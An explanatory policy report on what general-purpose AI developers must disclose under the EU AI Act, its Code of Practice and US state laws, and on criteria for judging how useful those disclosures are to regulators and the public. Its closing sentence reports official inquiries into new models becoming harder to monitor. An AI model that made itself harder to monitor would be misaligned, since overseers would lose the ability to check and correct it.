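# Judging the usefulness of general-purpose AI developers' disclosures for regulators and civil society

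## What developers must disclose, and to whom

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The best-known kind is the large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The same model can draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question. To make a general-purpose model, a developer runs a very large body of text, images or other data through a training program, which adjusts billions of numbers (the model's weights, or parameters) until the output is good enough to use.

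A developer knows things about its model that regulators and other outsiders cannot learn by using it. The developer chose the training data and has tested unreleased versions, including some without the safeguards that make the released model refuse dangerous requests. It can also study how people use the model and, for some models, read intermediate reasoning that users do not see. Even when a developer publishes the weights, nobody can tell what the model can do just by inspecting them. Someone has to test it, and good tests take time, computing power and skill.

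Lawmakers have responded by requiring developers to record some of this information and hand it over. The main laws are the EU's 2024 AI Act and three US state laws, in California, New York and Illinois. In this report, a disclosure is any information that a developer gives a regulator or the public about its models or practices, whether or not a law requires it.

### EU duties for every general-purpose model

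Article 53 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, applies to all developers of general-purpose models, which the Act calls "providers". Each must draw up and keep up to date technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The developer has to hand this over only when asked by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises general-purpose models. National authorities can also obtain the documentation, but the public cannot, because the Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets. Companies that want to build the model into their own systems get separate documentation, which must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do.

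The *Code of Practice* (2025) provides the detail. It is a voluntary code drafted for the Commission by independent experts, with working group chairs including Nuria Oliver, Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code includes a standard form for technical documentation. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers the model's architecture and size, its intended uses, the training method, the sources and volume of the data, and the computing power and energy consumed. Each item is marked as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. When the AI Office requests information, it must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may request only the items it strictly needs. Signatories keep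 old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

Article 53 also requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. They fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before they place the model on the EU market. The summary begins with the identity of the developer and the model, the types of data (text, images and so on) and the overall size of the training data. Each new version links to earlier ones. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights under EU law. The Commission aims for only a modest level of detail, and its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template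 as a "common minimal baseline".

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its weights and architecture public, do not have to provide the technical documentation or the documents for companies building on the model. They must still provide the training-data summary. The exemption does not apply to the most capable models.

All these duties began on 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began, so a gap in the public record for an older model is not yet a breach.

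### EU duties for the most advanced models

The Act requires much more of a smaller group of developers, those whose models carry "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that could cause large-scale harm across the EU, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would fall under these rules. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to adjust it.

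Under Article 55, developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The Code adds a safety framework, a report on each model and deadlines in days for incident reports, none of which the article mentions. A developer that has not signed the Code must still satisfy the Commission by "alternative adequate means", and its documents may look different.

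Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

**The safety framework** sets out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. It must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and for each risk at least one tier must be above any the current model has reached. It also describes the safeguards needed at each tier, estimates when a future model will reach a new tier, and names who in the company is responsible. The developer must have final internal approval for the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within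 five business days of approval. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year and, as part of the review, records any times it failed to follow its own rules.

**The Model Report** covers a single model and is the fullest account that any regulator receives. The developer must justify in detail its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report contains all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk and describes how the developer ran and scored the tests. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can assess the results without relying on the score alone. It also includes reports from outside evaluators, where confidentiality allows, and a description of how the developer expects to develop the model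 further over the next six months.

Developers must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may take up to 15 more business days, provided that it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead with the release. Developers must send updates for their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

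The public sees much less of both documents. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken a safeguard. This wording gives developers considerable discretion over what outsiders see.

**The serious-incident report** goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm, and the clock starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

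- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

A developer must report if it reasonably suspects that its model led to the harm. The first report describes the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. A near miss triggers none of these deadlines, though it can oblige the developer to update its Model Report. The Code does not require the developer to publish any incident report.

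### What the AI Office can do with its powers

The Commission could not enforce these duties for their first year, and gained the power to do so on 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a page of guidance, the Commission says its first tool of choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and that it will use formal powers where those talks are not sufficient.

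The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information under Article 91. It may demand the documentation the Act already requires or any further information it needs to judge compliance. It must give the legal basis, purpose and deadline for each request. The first such requests went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

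If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, this access may extend to the source code, the weights and the machines that host the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the examiners did. In principle, the regulation thus provides a way to check a developer's written account against the model.

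The Scientific Panel has a part in both procedures. It is a body of independent experts, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to pose a systemic risk. The alert may lead to an evaluation. The panel cannot demand documents from a developer directly. If it needs them for its work, it must send a reasoned request to the Commission, which may then ask the developer.

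Under Article 93, the Commission may require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and may restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for infringing the Act, refusing information or access, or intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer that leaves an unfavourable test result out of its reply to a formal request can therefore be fined for the omission alone.

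### Three US states

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but laws in California, New York and Illinois partly fill the gap. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey finds that all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

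California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes its heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework on their websites and follow it. When they release a new model, or a substantially changed version of an existing one, they must also publish a transparency report that describes the model and its intended uses and summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks.

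Two further Californian disclosures go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public cannot observe this internal use, since a company may use a model for months before anyone outside knows it exists.

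New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must report incidents to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws, but it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

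The EU's AI Office receives more information from developers than any American agency does, mostly in confidence. The US state laws give state agencies less but require developers to publish their safety frameworks. A campaigner in Brussels may well learn more about a company's safety framework from California's law than from the EU's.

### System cards

Developers were publishing documents about their models before any of these laws existed. The most common is the system card (some companies call it a model card), which is released with a new model and describes its tests, limits and safeguards. System cards can run to hundreds of pages. They follow no common template, so each developer decides which tests to include and how much to explain.

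Developers can now meet some disclosure requirements with documents they publish voluntarily. In California, a developer can meet its duty to publish a transparency report by including the required information in its system card. In the EU, a developer may give the AI Office its Model Report through a public link if it is willing to publish the full report.

| Document | Who receives it | When it is due | Public? |
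|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (EU) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Ready when the model goes on the market | No |
| Training-data summary (EU) | Everyone | Before the model goes on the market | Yes |
| Safety framework (EU Code) | AI Office | Within five business days of internal approval | Summary, where necessary |
| Model Report (EU Code) | AI Office | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Summary, where necessary |
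| Serious-incident report (EU Code) | AI Office; national authorities where applicable | First report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| Safety framework (California) | Everyone | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| Transparency report (California) | Everyone | By the model's release | Yes |
| Incident report (California) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| Summary of risks from internal use (California) | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months by default | No |
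| Safety framework (New York) | Everyone | From January 2027 | Yes |
| Incident report (New York) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, from January 2027 | No |
| System card (voluntary) | Everyone | Usually at release | Yes |

These documents have four main uses. Experts such as the members of the Scientific Panel review them to judge whether a developer's tests support its conclusions. Public bodies and outside researchers use them in partnerships with developers to study questions that neither side could answer alone. Officials draw on them when writing or revising laws, codes and thresholds. In civil society, journalists, rights holders and campaign groups use them to compare what a company has promised with what it does, and for this they depend almost entirely on what developers publish.

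## What it means for a disclosure to be useful

A disclosure is useful to the degree that it helps a particular reader make a better decision than they would have made without it. Readers have different decisions to make. The AI Office decides whether to test a model itself, a legislator decides where to set a threshold, and a novelist decides whether to sue. Usefulness therefore depends on the reader as well as the document. A Model Report may lead the AI Office to investigate a model and still be of no use to the novelist, who cannot see it.

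Accounting standards rest on a similar idea. The IFRS Foundation, whose standards many countries use, says the purpose of financial reports is to help investors and lenders decide whether to put resources into a company. It describes relevant information as "capable of making a difference to decisions" and says the cost of producing it limits what the standards can demand (IFRS Foundation, 2011). US federal agencies face a comparable test when they want to collect information from ten or more people. According to the White House budget office, approval depends on the agency's need for the information, its "practical utility" and the burden on those who must supply it (OMB, 2017).

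### Transparency, compliance and accuracy

Greater transparency, in the sense of a developer revealing more, does not always help. In *Disclosure*, a review of research on disclosure laws, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) count among the drawbacks of disclosure the time people spend on a document and the attention it draws away from other information. US home-loan borrowers face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do little to curb predatory lending, according to Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) concludes that even partial disclosures about AI systems can improve users' decisions, provided people can interpret and act on them.

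A disclosure can do what the law requires without being useful. As Shen and colleagues point out, a developer that must describe its training data could comply by listing thousands of sources in no order of importance, or by writing "publicly available online content". Neither would help a novelist find out whether her books were among the data. A system card that no law requires may also be very useful.

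Accuracy matters, but an accurate figure can still mislead. Since the late 1980s, US factories have had to disclose how many pounds of toxic chemicals they release. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes how journalists treated pounds as a measure of danger and wrote headlines about the "worst polluters". This encouraged managers to cut the total weight of their emissions, even though the risk to the public depended on how toxic the chemicals were and how many people were exposed to them. An imperfect report can still be well worth having.

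### Putting a value on a report

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it reduces the expected loss from a decision. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, credit Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with the first detailed account of the method, and use it to work out which further data would most improve estimates of HIV prevalence in London. Applied to a developer's report, the value is the expected loss of the best decision without the report, minus the expected loss when the reader acts on it:

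`V = min E[L(d, θ)] − E[ min E[L(d, θ) | R] ]`

Here θ is the true state of the model, d is a decision open to the reader, L is the resulting loss and R is the content of the report. Each minimum is the loss from the best available decision. The outer expectation in the second term averages over everything the report might contain. Finding the net benefit also requires subtracting the resources used to obtain the information, which here include the developer's time writing the report and the regulator's time reading it.

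Suppose one model in five has deficient safeguards. An independent evaluation always finds and fixes the fault, at a loss of 1, while a missed fault causes a loss of 10. Without a report, the regulator can evaluate every model, at a loss of 1 per model, or evaluate none, at an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 per model, so it does best to evaluate them all.

Suppose that developers submit reports that look alarming for 80 per cent of deficient models and 10 per cent of sound ones. Of 100 models, 20 are deficient, and 16 of these have alarming reports, as do 8 of the 80 sound models. The regulator evaluates these 24 models and lets the other 76 through, 4 of them with faults. Its total loss is 24 + (4 × 10) = 64, or 0.64 per model, so the report is worth 0.36 per model, although it is wrong about 12 models in 100. A report that was never wrong would be worth 0.8 per model, because the regulator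 would still have to evaluate the 20 deficient models to fix their faults.

An evaluation costs a tenth as much as a missed fault, so the regulator is right to skip it whenever the chance of a fault is below 10 per cent. After a reassuring report, that chance is 4 in 76, or about 5 per cent.

Developers have a reason to make their reports reassuring. If they write the reports so that only 30 per cent of deficient models look alarming, a regulator that still relies on them will evaluate 14 models and miss 14 faults. Its loss rises to 1.54 per model, which is more than it would lose with no reports. A regulator that knows the reports are slanted can work out that 14 of the 86 reassuring ones, or 16 per cent, conceal a fault. It should therefore evaluate every model, at a loss of 1, so the reports have no value to it.

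| What the regulator does | Evaluations per 100 models | Missed faults per 100 models | Loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluates every model | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Evaluates no model | 0 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Relies on the original reports | 24 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Relies on the shaded reports | 14 | 14 | 1.54 |

With these numbers, the report has value to this regulator only if more than 60 per cent of deficient models look alarming, so revealing just over half of them would not be enough.

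The result also depends on the regulator being able to evaluate every model. Suppose it can evaluate only 10 of every 100 models. If it picks them at random, it loses 1.90 per model. If it picks from those with alarming reports, it loses 1.43 with the original reports and 1.67 with the shaded ones. An overstretched regulator can therefore benefit from a poor report that a well-funded one should ignore.

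The value of a report also depends on what its reader already knows. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study people who receive advice from an AI system, but their mathematics applies to any two sources of information. They define the marginal value of a new source as the value of both sources together minus the value of the one the reader already has. This can be much smaller or much larger than the value of the new source on its own.

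Two documents might each look alarming for half of the deficient models and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Either document alone is no use to a regulator that can evaluate every model. If their errors are independent, the regulator can reduce its loss to 0.80 per model by evaluating only the models for which at least one document looks alarming. If the second document just repeats the first, it adds nothing, and a regulator that mistakes it for independent confirmation will skip evaluations it should run and lose 1.18 per model. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and it is easy to make when a system card and a Model Report draw on the same internal tests.

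More information can lead even a reader who uses it perfectly to a worse final decision, if she does less checking of her own as a result. By her own reckoning, the effort she saves makes up for the poorer decision; otherwise she could ignore the information and check as before. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows how this can happen with advice from AI systems. The problem cannot arise when there are only two possible states, such as sound and deficient, but real models can be deficient in many ways. It matters for regulation because the regulator saves the effort while the public bears most of the harm.

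### Readers' routines and developers' responses

The formula gives the most that readers could gain from a report. Their actual gain depends on whether they read it and can act on it. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), the best-known study of when this happens, analysed eighteen US and international transparency policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant to help.

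*The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) describes disclosure as a cycle. A law requires an organisation to publish new information. Readers notice it, weigh it up and act differently. The organisation then notices the change, works out the reason and changes its own practices. The cycle can break at any point. It is most likely to hold when the information becomes part of how readers ordinarily make decisions, and their reactions become part of how the organisation makes its own. The paper calls this "double-sided embeddedness" and considers it the most important condition for success.

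Readers are more likely to use information if it helps them achieve something they already want, if they can understand it, and if it reaches them when and where they make the decision. Since 1997, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, so customers see it as they decide whether to go in. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

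Hospital report cards in New York and Pennsylvania had much less effect. Few patients knew about or used them, and many had little choice of hospital because of where they lived, what their insurance covered or how suddenly they fell ill. A US law that requires employers to give 60 days' notice of large plant closures also did little for workers. The notice was easy to understand, but it did not create other jobs or show people who had spent decades at one company how to look for work.

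Fung and colleagues judged three of the eight US policies they compared in 2004 to be highly effective: restaurant grades, company financial reporting and mortgage lending disclosure. Mortgage disclosure is the closest to AI regulation because its main readers were organisations. Banks had to publish lending figures by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Campaign groups used the figures to negotiate with individual banks, and regulators considered them when banks applied to merge. These applications gave regulators a fixed occasion to read the figures and banks a strong reason to care what was in them. The AI Act provides no such occasion, because developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so officials do not have to make a decision when they receive a Model Report.

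The main users of a disclosure may not be the intended ones. Researchers judged toxic pollution reporting moderately effective. Home buyers and local residents made little use of the figures, but federal regulators, who had been trying for years to tighten the rules without reliable data, began using them at once.

These judgements are limited by the evidence behind them. They rest on other people's studies, which Fung and colleagues acknowledge are of uneven quality, and they cover eight mature, well-studied policies, leaving out schemes that faded early. Most of these policies also depended on the choices of large numbers of ordinary people. The AI Office, by contrast, is a single expert reader that can act on a developer directly, so it does not need market pressure to complete the cycle. It still needs a routine for making decisions based on the reports it reads.

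The reader of a disclosure also needs the capacity to act on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm whose evaluations of an AI system produced findings every fortnight, while the firm updated the live system only three times in five months. This suggests that the firm lacked the capacity to fix problems rather than information about them, although it may instead have had a policy of grouping many changes into a few releases. More frequent reports would probably not have helped this firm much, and they would not help a regulator with a backlog of unread reports.

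### Three gaps between a disclosure and its purpose

Shen and colleagues apply this kind of criticism to laws on the disclosure of AI training data and identify three gaps. They focus mainly on the EU AI Act and California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their datasets.

**The specification gap** is the gap between a law's goal and the information needed to reach it. Someone who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her personal data needs a way to check the dataset for them, but existing laws require only general descriptions. The same description could be true whether or not her data are in the dataset, so even an honest one cannot help her decide what to do.

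**The enforcement gap** is the difference between what the law requires and what authorities can secure in practice. Developers may publish nothing or publish false information. AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any particular agency, and the state law likely to apply caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. Fully disclosing the use of copyrighted books may lead to a much more expensive lawsuit, so some developers may find it cheaper to break the disclosure law. In the worked example, shaded reports result from such incentives.

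**The outcome gap**, which Shen and colleagues also call the impact gap, is the gap between disclosing information and changing developers' behaviour. A reader who understands a disclosure may still have no good alternative if every capable model was trained on the same kind of web data. The workers who received notice of plant closures had a similar problem. Ordinary users can rarely make sense of full data disclosures, so Shen and colleagues recommend designing them for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can interpret them for others.

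The distinction is useful because each gap needs a different remedy. Higher fines will not help if the law requires the wrong information, and even with better requirements, someone has to check what developers disclose. The paper's evidence for its diagnosis is incomplete, since it consists mostly of legal analysis and comparisons with other industries and does not measure how readers used AI disclosures. The paper also dates from January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models.

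The outcome gap also sets a higher standard than usefulness does. If the novelist learns from a disclosure that a developer used her books and wins compensation, the disclosure was useful to her, even if the developer keeps training its models as before. Likewise, a regulator may find a report useful when it leads them to conclude that no action is necessary.

### Disclosures that nobody reads

One objection to the definition is that a disclosure can do good even if nobody reads it. A developer that must describe its safeguards may improve them first, in case someone reads the description. Loewenstein and colleagues call this the "telltale heart effect", after Edgar Allan Poe's story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart.

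A disclosure can change what companies do even when it has little effect on buyers. Most studies of calorie labels found little or no effect on what customers ordered. Yet a comparison of fast-food menus from 2005 to 2011 found that restaurants in areas with labelling laws had added healthier main dishes. The benefit was modest, since the average calorie content of main dishes changed no differently there than elsewhere. Similarly, energy labels on household appliances affected buyers weakly and manufacturers much more strongly. Some companies act even before the information is published. Fung and colleagues report that US manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out.

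The benefit could be larger than what a regulator gains from reading the reports. In the worked example, the duty to report might lead developers to fix so many faults that only one model in twenty was deficient. If the regulator knew this, it could stop evaluating models and lose only 0.5 per model, without reading any reports. It would save 0.5, compared with the 0.36 it saved by reading the original reports.

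Unread reports may not have this effect for long. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that companies overestimate how closely the public is watching, and question whether the effect will last once companies realise this. Disclosure can also make behaviour worse. In laboratory experiments, advisers who had a financial reason to mislead did better when they disclosed it, and the people they advised did worse. The advisers seem to have felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate. A developer might likewise feel freer to release a risky model once it has described the risks in a system card.

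Sometimes the document has a reader inside the company. Fung and colleagues note that safety or environmental managers can use a disclosure duty to win support for improvements that their coworkers had resisted. If a chief executive decides to delay a release because of a draft Model Report, the report has improved a decision and is useful in the ordinary sense.

The benefit described in the objection comes from the duty to disclose, not from the information in the document, so the definition of usefulness can stay the same. But usefulness cannot be the only test of a disclosure law. If the AI Office found that a certain kind of report had never affected its decisions, it would have good reason to redesign the report. Before abolishing the requirement, it would need to find out whether the requirement had made developers behave better.

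### Facts that nobody knows to ask for

A second objection is that regulators cannot know in advance which facts they will need. This problem is most serious for models that a company uses only internally. Once a model is on the market, regulators can learn about it from users, researchers and competitors. For internal systems, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators have no independent way to find out which ones exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. An agency may also have to show that a model falls under its authority before it can demand the information it needs to show this.

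Other facts are missing because nobody recorded them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that information about what happens when people use AI tools in real settings is often not collected, even when the developer runs the service itself. If a tool later causes harm and this information was not collected, a regulator has no records of its use to request.

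This objection means the definition has to change to cover decisions that a reader may face in the future, as well as the one at hand. The formula can include them if we multiply the value of the information for each possible decision by the probability that the decision will arise, then add up the results. If a log has a one in fifty chance of preventing a loss of 10, it is worth 0.2 today, even though probably nobody will ever read it. Whether a developer should have to keep the log depends on whether keeping it costs less than that.

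Without some limit, the wider definition would justify demanding everything, since almost any fact might matter one day. AASB's *Qualitative characteristics of useful financial information*, part of the Australian accounting framework, offers a limit by defining information as material if leaving it out "could reasonably be expected to influence decisions" by the report's main readers. The same standard for AI would require a regulator to name a decision it can reasonably expect to face and explain how the information would affect that decision. The AI Office must already state a purpose when it requests information, and that statement could meet this requirement.

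A duty to keep records is often enough, and it burdens developers and regulators less than a duty to submit them. In the EU, for example, developers must keep technical documentation but hand it over only on request. This fails when the regulator does not know there is anything to request, as with a powerful model that has never been released outside the company. In those cases the developer has to tell the regulator, without being asked, at least that the model exists and roughly what it can do.

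Any calculation made in advance will still miss some of a disclosure's value. The formula requires a list of possible states of the world with a probability for each, and nobody can list a danger they haven't imagined. A regulator that discovers such a danger in a developer's report can recognise only afterwards how useful the report was.

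## The criteria, and where they conflict

A regulator drafting a reporting requirement cannot calculate how useful each future report will be. It needs simpler tests, based on properties that usually make a disclosure more useful. The eight criteria below cover most of what accountants, legislators and researchers look for. All of them depend on the reader, as usefulness does.

### Eight criteria

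Several of the examples come from NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024). NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, compared the documents developers published with their models around 2023.

**Relevance to a decision.** A disclosure is relevant if different content could have led the reader to decide differently. Google's model card for PaLM 2 described the model's intended uses and known limitations, which could have persuaded a company to drop a planned product. OpenAI's technical report called GPT-4 a "Transformer-style model" that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). This was true of nearly every large language model at the time, so it is very unlikely to have changed a reader's decision.

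A disclosure is **specific** if it is precise enough to rule out possibilities that matter to the reader. Meta's model card for LLaMA broke the training data down by source, with 67 per cent from CCNet, a filtered collection of web pages, and 4.5 per cent from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For Llama 2, Meta described the data as a "new mix of data from publicly available sources", which ruled out very little. It also said the mix contained nothing from its own products and services, which would have been useful to Facebook users worried that their data had been included.

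**Completeness.** A complete disclosure contains everything the reader needs for the decision. The BigScience project published a short model card for its language model BLOOMZ, a separate card listing the sources of the training data, and a paper on how it had fine-tuned the model (trained it further for particular tasks). Google's model card for PaLM 2 had little detail about the training data, and Google published no model card for Bard, the chatbot that ran on PaLM 2. OpenAI withheld even more about GPT-4, including its size and training method, but said so. Omitting information does less damage when the developer admits it, because readers can then allow for the gap.

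**Comparability.** Disclosures are comparable if they give the same fact in the same form for two developers, or for two versions of one model. The European Commission's template for training-data summaries helps with both, since all developers fill in the same headings and link each new version to earlier ones. By contrast, readers can't tell from Meta's model cards for LLaMA and Llama 2 whether the share of computer code in the training data rose or fell between the two versions.

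**Timeliness.** A timely disclosure reaches the reader before the decision it could affect. Californian developers must warn an authority within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger, which may leave time to act. The summaries of risks from internal use that they send the state each quarter are less timely. If a company starts using a powerful model internally the day after it files a summary, the state may not hear about it for almost three months.

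A disclosure is **verifiable** if someone other than the developer can check that it is true. Anyone who downloads the weights of Llama 2 can count its parameters. Outsiders have no comparable way to check Meta's claim that it kept its users' data out of the training mix, so they must rely mainly on the company's word.

**Ease of finding.** The intended reader should be able to find a disclosure without already knowing it exists. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks on their own websites, where a journalist would probably look first. System cards are public too, but most people who use chatbots have never heard of them. NTIA suggests that the government could host disclosures centrally, as it does US company filings in the public database EDGAR.

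A disclosure is **intelligible** if its intended reader can draw the right conclusion from it. Almost anyone can understand a warning not to rely on a model for medical advice. A table of unexplained test scores may be clear to an engineer, but it doesn't help a parent who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for a child.

### What existing schemes share

Most of these criteria are older than AI regulation. The accounting frameworks of the IFRS Foundation and Australia require financial information to be relevant and to represent the facts faithfully, meaning it should be complete, neutral and free from error. They also list comparability, verifiability, timeliness and understandability as qualities that make information more useful. Neutrality is not a separate criterion among the eight here, because a reader can detect a slant only by checking what a document contains or noticing what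 it omits.

AI policy was slower to set out such details. In 2024, Howell and Ifayemi's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, written for the non-profit Partnership on AI, compared eight frameworks from the US, the EU, the UK and international bodies. The frameworks emphasised documentation but gave few details about its form or content. The EU's Code of Practice has since filled much of this gap for developers who sign it.

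| Criterion | Accounting frameworks | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Required | The AI Office may request only items it strictly needs |
| Specificity | Not listed separately | The training-data summary must be "sufficiently detailed" |
| Completeness | Part of faithful representation | The Model Report must contain all results that bear on systemic risk |
| Comparability | Listed | Standard documentation form; template for training-data summaries |
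| Timeliness | Listed | Deadlines for frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports |
| Verifiability | Listed | Random samples of test inputs and outputs; power to test the model |
| Ease of finding | Not listed | Training-data summaries must be public |
| Intelligibility | Listed as understandability | Companies building on a model must get a good understanding of it |

The Code also requires signatories to control their documentation for quality and integrity, keep it as evidence that they comply with the Act, and protect it from unintended changes. Integrity means that a document the AI Office opens in 2030 is unchanged since the developer wrote it in 2026. This helps with comparisons over time and lets an investigator establish what a company had recorded before something went wrong. Integrity is no substitute for verifiability, however, because a false statement can also remain unaltered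 for ten years. The Code is vaguer about quality, and encourages signatories to follow established protocols and technical standards.

Some criteria are close to all-or-nothing. The formula gives a report a value of zero if it could not change any decision, arrives too late or means nothing to its reader, however specific and complete it is. Completeness, specificity and comparability come in degrees, and improving one of them often makes a report worse in another way.

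### Completeness and readability

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, are the best-known critics of disclosure laws. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandated disclosure usually fails and that legislators should largely stop relying on it. A single document may be too long and complex to absorb, which they call the overload effect. Even short documents pile up until nobody could read them all, which they call the accumulation effect. Simplifying a form does not reduce the number of documents, and it may not help much with overload, because a complicated choice remains complicated in plain words. They add that most people do not want to become experts before making a decision.

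Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about ordinary people faced with loan terms, medical consent forms and privacy notices. Their argument applies well to system cards, if the aim is to inform the public. NTIA similarly compares developers' varied technical documents to dense privacy notices. The argument is weaker against a Model Report, whose readers at the AI Office are paid to read it and can ask questions, although documents can accumulate for officials as easily as for consumers.

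NTIA recommends publishing the same information at several levels of depth, from a short label for the public to full detail for experts. But whoever writes the short version decides what most people see. In the EU, developers write the public summaries of their own safety frameworks and Model Reports, and could leave out an unfavorable test result without any outside reader noticing. To limit this, a regulator could specify in advance what the summary must contain and require each claim to cite the supporting passage in the full report, which would let an official check a summary in an afternoon.

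### Common templates and unusual models

NTIA found that differences between developers' documents made it hard to compare their models. These differences also made it hard to tell whether a developer had hidden a missing fact or didn't know it. A template helps with both problems, because readers can see which boxes are empty.

Developers can answer the same disclosure question in ways that aren't comparable. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warns that readers could misinterpret figures such as the computing power needed to run a model, because developers have no standard way to measure it. The paper proposes removing the disclosure requirement, but agreeing on a method of measurement would address the same problem and still give readers the figure.

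Templates also have drawbacks. Howell and Ifayemi favour common formats but warn against settling on a "lowest common denominator", the minimum that every government and company will accept. A template also has no heading for a problem that its designers did not foresee. The Code's standard documentation form, for example, has no heading for how hard a model is to monitor. By late November 2026, according to Uuk, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

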